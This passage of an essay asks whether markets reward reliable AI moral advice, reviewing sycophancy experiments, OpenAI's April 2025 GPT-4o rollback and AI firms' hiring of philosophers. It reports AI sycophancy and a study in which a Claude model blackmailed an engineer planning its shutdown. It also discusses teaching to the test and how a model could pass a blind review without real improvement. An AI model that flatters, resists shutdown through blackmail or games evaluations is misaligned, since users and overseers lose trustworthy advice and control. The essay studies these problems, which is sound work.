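Bad advice can also go unnoticed because it feels like progress. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studies people who try to discover a hidden rule by asking an assistant for examples. Suppose the rule is "rising numbers" but a user guesses "rising even numbers". An assistant that draws its examples from the user's guess will offer 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. Every example fits, so the user becomes surer of a wrong answer. In the experiment, people who saw random sequences that obeyed the true rule ran into numbers that contradicted their guess. The father could be misled in the same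 way as the user if he already suspects that he should mind his own business, because a model that gives him four good reasons to do so will seem thorough.

### How readers rate AI moral advice

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared his advice with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

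In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) repeated the comparison with more demanding judges. Because GPT-4o's training data might have included some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used, they chose 20 dilemmas that the Times had published after the release of their own model, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example. Their 187 participants included business students and a panel of academics and clergy who specialise in ethics. Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found the model's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who saw both without knowing which was which chose the model's 57% of the time.

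Laypeople chose the model's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3% and the ethics specialists 55.5%. Only 11 specialists made this comparison, so their result does not rule out a clear preference for either source.

The advice may really have been as good as Appiah's, in which case a capable model already supplies what the market wants. Or the readers may have responded to fluent, well-organised prose. An earlier experiment with a similar result drew this objection. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral judgments above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the preference to style. Matching the style to Appiah's, as Meincke and colleagues did, partly meets the objection.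 But a reader's rating can't show whether the reader has missed something. A better test would be to plant a subtle fallacy in half of the answers and see whether readers rated those answers lower.

Meincke and colleagues also measured how distrust of AI advice changes once people read it. In a second experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser when participants had read only the dilemmas. Among those who also read both answers, the figure was 53.2% when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Such a shift would make sense for a product people can judge by trying it, such as a restaurant meal, but these participants had learned only that the moral advice read well.

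### Flattery and candour

Flattering advice is easier to study than advice in general because researchers can define its fault in advance. An AI system is sycophantic when it agrees with its users or praises them more than they deserve. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When a Reddit forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time on average.

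Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which the forum had ruled against them, and read a reply that either cleared them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also rated their trust in the flattering model 8 to 9% higher and their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

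The flattery also made participants more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

However, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the critical model in the live chats to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That model condemned everyone, including people who may have done nothing wrong, so some of those who preferred the flattering model may have been right to do so.

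In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a flattering assistant, a challenging one and a neutral one that presented several points of view, then choose one to continue with. The flatterer was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected from random choice. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In another of the experiments, participants rated a flattering assistant much higher than a neutral one for care and validation, but about the same for information. These users wanted company as well as advice, and they seem to have chosen the flatterer because it was better company, not because they mistook flattery for better advice.

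But people don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, on subjects such as investing, public policy and sharing money with a stranger. Some discussed a decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to make them feel confident in the option they already leaned towards. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again.

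The ordinary chatbot also did some good. It moved people's choices about a fifth of a standard deviation away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate on questions with right answers. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they were leaning. A chatbot that flatters people can apparently still give useful advice if it mentions a few considerations they had neglected.

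Users don't reward extra flattery, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that they trust a model less when it flatters them less. They made four versions of one model by changing its instructions and repeatedly challenged each on factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended up with 81.9% of answers right, the ordinary version with 59.6%, and the most flattering version with 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, and found it less respectful. The flattering versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one.

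People never saw the versions' factual mistakes in these discussions, so they didn't knowingly choose a less accurate model. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. If people mainly disliked a cold manner, a developer could make an honest model more popular by making it more polite, but this would help less if they disliked hearing that they might be wrong.

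Together, the two studies suggest that developers have already found roughly the amount of flattery that users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar levels of flattery in 54 other models from eight companies, with no clear upward trend since 2024.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Users' approval can be misleading, as OpenAI learned when it released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

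Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model to judge its behaviour said that it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

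Users soon complained, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

In a sense, this was a market correcting a mistake within days. Each user in the trial probably saw only a few pleasant answers, whereas after the launch people could compare notes and see that the model was flattering everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. With that many users, q was close to 100% for flattery this obvious.

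Ordinary flattery doesn't provoke complaints like those that followed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment came from a November 2024 version of the model, months before that update. The replies told people they were not at fault in disputes where the forum thought they were, and readers rated them highly. The complaints set a limit on flattery, but they still left room for much more of it than a reliable adviser would allow.

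### Reputation, reviewers and attentive readers

Reputation might reward reliability more slowly. A developer could become known for honest advice, just as a garage that cheats its customers will eventually get a bad name. But a reputation can only reflect what customers have found out, which is why, as theory had predicted, letting sellers build one made little difference in the 936-person experiment on credence goods.

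Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. But the participants in their own experiment trusted the accurate version less. If reputations grow out of experiences like theirs, a less accurate model could become known as the trustworthy one. A developer has a better chance of earning a deserved reputation through work that customers can check, such as finding errors in invoices. Customers might then assume that its model's moral advice is equally careful, but the evidence is mixed on whether reliability transfers from one kind of work to another.

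Professional reviewers could judge advice on buyers' behalf, as they do with cars and wine. A reviewer can put thousands of questions to a model and compare its answers, which no single customer would do. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing a quarrel from both sides. The ordinary version of their model told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6% of the pairs, and the most flattering version did so in 62.7%. Sometimes neither party is at fault, so the ideal rate isn't zero, but a high rate is a bad sign, and the two people quarrelling couldn't detect it themselves. If reviewers published such figures, buyers could compare models on this kind of flattery before choosing one, as they can with any search good. The figures wouldn't show whether the model's verdict on a particular quarrel was correct, because checking that would require the judgment that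 the customer lacks.

Readers can judge some of an argument's quality even when they can't check its conclusion. An attentive reader can notice a contradiction, or that an answer ignores opposing arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the newer GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o, by 0.18 points, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. These effects were larger than those of extra flattery, so users evidently notice some improvements, though perhaps only in clarity or manner.

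The evidence is less encouraging when people have something at stake. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the flattering replies were much less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person in the conflict, an omission any reader could have noticed. Yet participants described the flattering and critical models as fair or objective about equally often.

At present, then, buyers of moral advice mostly reward the appearance of good reasoning. They punish flattery once it becomes embarrassing, and they pay for general improvements they can feel. They may also leave a developer whose model becomes more candid, and the lost revenue belongs in c. Suppose a developer with $5 billion a year in consumer revenue spends $10 million on making its model more willing to disagree, and loses 1% of that revenue to a more agreeable rival. The cost of reliability is then $60 million, and with L still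 at $100 million, q would have to exceed 60%.

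## Who might pay for philosophical reliability

Ordinary users can't easily tell a sound moral argument from one that is merely persuasive, so they have little reason to pay extra for sound ones. Others spend money on AI too. Developers need their own models to behave acceptably, law firms and hospitals pay for good judgment as part of their business, and foundations can fund work that has no market. Courts can also make bad answers expensive. This spending encourages reliability only if someone notices when it is missing and then pays less.

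### Developers who need well-behaved models

Carlsmith argues that a developer can't make a safe product without some philosophy. Philosophers propose a definition of a concept such as knowledge, test it on unusual cases, and revise the definition or their judgments of the cases until the two agree. A language model faces a similar task whenever it must apply a concept to a case unlike the examples it learned from.

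Suppose a phone company uses a model that has learned not to lie to talk to customers who want to cancel. An elderly customer mentions that she rarely speaks to anyone, the model chats warmly with her about her garden for twenty minutes, and she keeps her contract. Everything the model said was true, but it may still have manipulated her. Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, and they allow Claude to appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Two people could accept that definition and still disagree about whether the model manipulated her.

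Carlsmith also gives reasons why a developer might need only a little philosophy. It takes little philosophy to classify the most dangerous things a model could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, as wrong. A model's concepts have to hold up only under the pressure the model actually puts on them, and a well-behaved model that is unsure can often ask. Carlsmith would leave many of the finer questions until safe AI systems can help with them. He makes an exception for manipulation, because a highly capable model could manipulate the people working on those questions. A developer could therefore meet its own safety needs and stop long before its model reasoned well about pigs.

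Developers have begun to hire philosophers, though nobody outside the companies seems to know how many. Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the subject for The Economist, couldn't get good numbers but thought that philosophers held fairly senior positions, according to NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026). Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists five at Anthropic, including one about to join, and five at Google DeepMind, and says there are probably others. One of the five at Anthropic is Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist who was giving up an associate professorship at the University of Illinois, as Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* repeats Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds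 of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. If that is true, most of them must have been occasional advisers.

Their best-known product is Claude's constitution. Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections, including the one on honesty. Sixteen outsiders, including a Catholic bishop, a priest and several AI risk researchers, gave detailed comments, and Claude models wrote first drafts of some passages. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and changed the Model Spec in some places where respondents disagreed with it. That brings the rules closer to public opinion, which may be a poor guide on questions like the moral standing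 of animals.

There is some evidence on whether this work changes the models. The constitution explains the reasons for its rules, which the University of Dundee, where Askell studied, describes as an empirical bet that a model will handle unforeseen cases better if it understands those reasons. Anthropic has tested a similar idea. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model that sometimes misbehaved in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted such temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

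In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The philosophers' text also made the training chats about users' ethical dilemmas much more effective. As the last step in producing those chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19 times as high.

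These results are good evidence that the philosophers aren't there only for show, but weaker evidence that anyone has bought philosophical reliability, because blackmail is easy to recognise as wrong and easy to count. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios very similar to the test improved the test result without improving behaviour in a broader audit. Developers have no such audit for the quality of a model's moral arguments, so they could miss the same problem there. Askell and colleagues also write that they care less about Claude's "ethical theorizing" than about its conduct in particular situations.

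The closest thing to a direct purchase of philosophical reliability is part-time work that the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes in a comment under the Daily Nous list. Elgin gives a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, asks what people ought to do and why, and challenges the weak points of its argument. He then reports to the company what went well and badly. The company is paying him to judge the reasoning, whatever the conclusion, but it can check his judgment only by paying another philosopher, who may disagree.

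Critics quoted by The Week suspect "ethics-washing", in which a company hires philosophers to look responsible and uses philosophical research as marketing. Carlsmith acknowledged related pressures when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, for Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, and he said his salary and shares could distort his views. He also gave an argument that the work matters little, since most of the catastrophic risk may come from models that disobey their written rules, however good the rules are, but he thought it was worth trying anyway.

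A constitution can be both useful training data and good publicity. But a company gets the publicity as soon as it announces the hire or publishes the document, whether or not the philosophy is any good.

### Professionals who buy judgment

Lawyers, doctors, fund managers and policy advisers have large budgets and charge for decisions on which competent colleagues disagree. An AI product that improved those decisions could sell for a high price. But the products that reach this market tend to replace the contested decision with a task whose result can be checked. Early in 2026 Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude Cowork that compares a contract with the customer's own negotiating playbook and flags the clauses that depart from it. The customer settles the hard question of what the playbook should contain before the model starts.

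Evaluations do much the same. Mercor's APEX-Agents, published in January 2026, has 480 tasks that investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote based on their own kinds of work. Each task has a rubric and a model answer, so the judgment a client would pay most for comes mostly from the task writer.

Litigation is more promising because opposing lawyers look for mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline on the other side had looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. An opposing lawyer will look just as hard for a term that changes its meaning between two paragraphs, so the chance that someone notices a failure (q in the test of whether reliability is profitable) is unusually high. A law firm therefore has a reason to pay for a model that finds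 holes in an argument. But the firm wants arguments that win for its client, and a model trained to supply them would learn what persuades judges.

The ethics board has no opponent because nobody represents the pigs. A hospital could appoint one member to argue the animals' side at each meeting, with their own model to help. This would take a few hours of someone's time, but bad arguments would be more likely to be exposed, and the hospital would have some basis for preferring one model to another.

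The supply of people who can notice bad judgment may also shrink. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this the "missing junior loop" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Experts learn to judge work by doing routine work for years, and companies are handing that work to AI. A law firm that stops training juniors saves money now but has fewer partners in fifteen years who can tell when a memo is wrong.

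### Courts, regulators and insurers

Legal liability can make bad advice costly for a company even when customers don't mind it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The tribunal only had to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's rules. If the chatbot had instead persuaded Moffatt that his grandmother wouldn't have minded him missing the funeral, he would have had no case, even though he might have regretted missing it for much longer.

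The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, makes a similar distinction. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A person who does something wrong on a chatbot's advice, or an ethics board that approves a cruel experiment on such advice, has not suffered any of these harms.

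The EU's AI Act comes closer to philosophy, because since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, 7% is $2.1 billion, so spending $10 million to prevent a violation would be worthwhile even if the chance of such a fine were only 1 in 200.

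So a regulator can make a developer pay a very large sum for getting one contested concept wrong. However, the developer needs to satisfy the regulator's reading of "manipulative", which it can do partly by hiring lawyers and keeping good records. The ban also covers only significant harm, and a few extra months of an unwanted phone contract probably don't count.

Insurance could turn rare, large penalties into a regular cost that falls when a model improves. Catalini and colleagues expect more companies to sell AI's results with a guarantee and bear the loss if the results are bad. Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered an early version of such insurance since 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its policy can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a customer-service chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Other insurers would prefer to avoid the risk.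 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

An insurer needs a loss it can value and a baseline it can measure, and moral advice usually offers neither. Insurers could perhaps cover consistency instead, charging less for a model that gives the same verdict no matter which side of a dispute is asking. A hospital might buy such a policy, since a lawyer for a patient it turned away could use inconsistent verdicts against it.

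### Science and AI research

Researchers would pay for philosophy if muddled concepts were holding up their experiments. The science of consciousness has had this problem. In 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter that called one of its leading theories, integrated information theory, pseudoscience. In 2025 a consortium called Cogitate published an experiment on 256 people that supporters of that theory and of a rival, the global neuronal workspace theory, had designed together. The results contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side abandoned its own. Part of the disagreement is about what a theory of consciousness has to explain, which more brain scans won't settle. A model that could clear this up would be valuable to the field, but the field has no large commercial sponsor. A charity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, paid for the experiment.

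AI research offers a better-funded case. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude misbehaved in their scenarios and found that it did so much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They concluded that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model could slip out of that character and act like the AIs it had read about in fiction. Whether the training had changed the model or only one of the parts it plays is almost a question about personal identity. Their answer suggested writing stories about well-behaved AI systems with other names, and this remedy worked.

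Conceptual work helped here, and researchers could tell because they could count the instances of blackmail. A developer has good reason to fund more such work. But the same example shows that this funding will go to philosophical questions whose answers change the result of an experiment. It won't go to the question of whether a being like Claude has moral standing unless the company's conduct depends on the answer.

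### Ordinary demand for clear writing and criticism

Perhaps none of this special demand is needed. Wei Dai and Timothy Williamson both treat philosophy as building general theories, but Ludwig Wittgenstein thought its proper work was to clarify language and free people from puzzles that arise when they misuse it. A commenter on strawberry calm's essay pointed out that if Wittgenstein was right, AI may already be approaching the best human level. Models are good at clarifying and criticising text, millions of people use them for this, and developers have strong reasons to improve them at it. On this view, a philosophically competent AI would help individuals clear up their confusions and would not need to solve the problem of personal identity.

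Demand for help with writing is large, since writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work. It is less clear that customers want what Wittgenstein was offering. Someone who pastes in a paragraph and asks for a clearer version usually wants it to read better. If the paragraph reads badly because its author uses "harm" in two senses, a polished version will hide the confusion. A good critic would explain the problem instead of polishing the paragraph, and many customers would find that annoying. OpenAI's treatment of writing in GPT-5.2 shows that even common uses can get lower priority than coding.

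In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl, a doctoral student at Utrecht, proposes a service that is easier to check. Noichl doubted in 2024 that language models would soon produce philosophy worth reading, but thought they could organise existing philosophy. In a pilot study, Noichl had models read 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI, identify the positions each one discussed, and score each position from −1 (the author argued against it) to 1 (the author argued for it). The resulting map of 6,059 positions placed opposing camps in famous arguments near each other.

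Each entry on the map is a claim a reader can verify in a few minutes, because the model had to record the exact passage behind it. An author would notice at once if the map listed them as supporting a view they have long attacked. Payment for such a service could therefore depend quite closely on its reliability. The map would help a philosopher see which objections nobody has answered, but it wouldn't answer them.

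### Prizes, grants and fellowships

The remaining money comes from funders who think the work matters and don't expect a profit. In 2024, AI Impacts ran a competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy with $25,000 in prizes, one of which went to Noichl's essay. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve-week fellowships on AI and human reasoning. The same year, the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that connects philosophy and AI, and the free-speech organisation FIRE announced $1 million in grants for AI tools that support truth-seeking.

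The competition's prize fund would buy one simulated copy of an ordinary website for a training environment, with about $5,000 left over. The billion dollars that Anthropic discussed spending on environments in a year is 40,000 times the prize fund and 1,000 times the Cosmos and FIRE grants. The comparison is slightly unfair, because essay prizes pay for ideas, which cost little to produce. Still, it means that nobody has yet tried to outbid the market for developers' attention.

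Judges of prizes and fellowships also decide only once, and winners keep the money even if their ideas turn out to be wrong. A buyer that keeps paying has more influence over what a developer does.

### A purchase commitment for philosophical advice

Governments and foundations have created a market for a neglected product before. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, and manufacturers expanded production because they knew someone would pay. This arrangement suits vaccines because a trial can show whether they work.

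Suppose a group of public hospitals and ministries promises to spend $50 million a year on access to AI models that pass a blind review by philosophers. The organisers recruit three utilitarians (who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare), three Kantians (who emphasise duties and respect for persons) and three virtue ethicists (who ask what a person of good character would do). They write 100 new questions about subjects such as animal experiments and the treatment of AI systems. For each question the reviewers read six essays, five by competing models and one by a human philosopher, without knowing which is which. A model passes if each school scores its essays at least as highly as the human ones.

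Paying philosophers $100 an hour to read 5,400 essays, at half an hour each, costs $270,000, which is trivial next to the purchase. Philosophers are too slow and expensive to grade every attempt during training, but a buyer can easily afford to have them examine a finished model once a year.

Unfortunately, a model could pass this test by never taking a position. Suppose every reviewer gives 9 out of 10 to an excellent essay from their own school, 4 to an excellent essay from another school, and 7 to a neat survey that commits to nothing. If the human authors come equally from the three schools, each school's reviewers give the human essays an average of (9 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 5.7. A model that writes only such surveys gets 7 from everyone and passes, while a model that writes excellent essays defending utilitarian conclusions gets 4 from the Kantians and fails.

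The organisers could require each essay to reach a definite verdict, and count errors instead of asking reviewers for scores. An alleged error would count only if a reviewer who shares the essay's conclusion agreed that it was one, so a Kantian could no longer mark down a utilitarian essay for being utilitarian. But an essay that makes few claims contains few errors, so developers would train their models to write short, cautious defences of whichever verdict needs the least argument.

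With $50 million at stake, a developer could go further. For $5 million, it could hire philosophers from the same three schools to rate 100,000 essays, train a model judge on the ratings, and then train its main model to score well with that judge. The model would learn some good philosophy and some of those schools' habits, and the blind reviewers couldn't separate the two because they share those habits. The developer might also enter many versions, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. If each of 27 mediocre versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 75% of the time. Limiting each developer to one entry would prevent this, but developers could still test versions privately beforehand.

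A subtler way to cheat is to sell a different product from the one the reviewers examined. Making a model candid enough for the philosophers could cost a developer some consumer revenue, so it would make commercial sense to sell the candid version to the public buyers and the agreeable one to everyone else. The father with the neglected dog next door would then get no benefit. Even the hospitals' version could behave differently in daily use, for example when a board member mentions that the study is already paid for. The buyers could hold back half the money, send the reviewers a random sample of the year's real conversations, and pay the rest only if those conversations met the standard.

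The choice of schools would remain contentious even if the organisers policed the test well. Utilitarians and Kantians read the same journals and mostly agree on what an argument is. But someone who works in the tradition of Jacques Derrida may think the essays these two schools most admire aren't philosophy, and the two schools often think the same of work in that tradition. If the organisers invite both sides, they may find that nothing passes, but inviting only one would decide much of the outcome in advance.

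Despite these faults, a commitment like this would probably improve the models somewhat. It would penalise crude fallacies and blatant flattery, and give someone inside each company an argument for reducing them. The sum is small compared with Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue in a single quarter, but a developer could value the certificate more than the money, and the certificate is also the source of the danger.

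### Improvement that outruns its appearance

Dai warned about this in a reply to a reader of the essay on AI-drawn hands. Dai thought that almost nobody at the time trusted AI to do philosophy because it was so plainly bad at it. If AI seemed to improve more than it really had, many more people would trust it, and they could be hard to talk out of it. Solving the easier parts of the problem might give people a false sense of security about the rest.

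Improving a model could lead to worse decisions if more people then follow its advice. Suppose ethics boards make bad decisions 5% of the time on their own, while a model gives bad advice 20% of the time and 5% of boards follow it. Out of 1,000 decisions, the 50 that follow the model include 10 bad ones and the other 950 include about 48, for a total of about 58. Suppose the model's error rate then falls to 10%, it passes the blind review, and half of all boards start to follow it. The 500 decisions that follow the model now include 50 bad ones and the other 500 include 25, for a total of 75.

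The result is a reason to publish an estimate of how often a certified model is still wrong, though nobody knows how to make one for moral questions. It isn't a reason to stop improving models, because it reverses if the model becomes better than the boards. Dai's premise has also weakened, since many readers already rate a model's moral advice as highly as a professional ethicist's, so some of the false confidence exists without certification.

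The six sources of money differ most in who would notice a failure:

| Source of money | What it buys | Who notices a failure | What payment follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Written rules and training that make a model behave acceptably | Staff, if they can count the misbehaviour | Reliability for countable misbehaviour, and reputation for the rest |
| Professional buyers | Advice that meets a firm's own standards | Opposing lawyers, clients and markets | Reliability where there is an opponent or a result, but also persuasiveness |
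| Courts, regulators and insurers | Fewer harms that someone can prove | Injured people, judges and insurers | Accuracy and physical safety, and rarely sound moral advice |
| Science and AI research | Concepts that make experiments work | Researchers, when an experiment depends on the concept | Reliability, on a narrow range of questions |
| Users who want writing and criticism | Clearer text and useful objections | Readers, if the text is unclear, but seldom if it hides a confusion | Mostly the appearance of clarity |
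| Prizes, grants and public purchasing | Whatever judges or reviewers approve | The reviewers, if anyone pays them to keep looking | Reviewers' approval, which developers can train towards |
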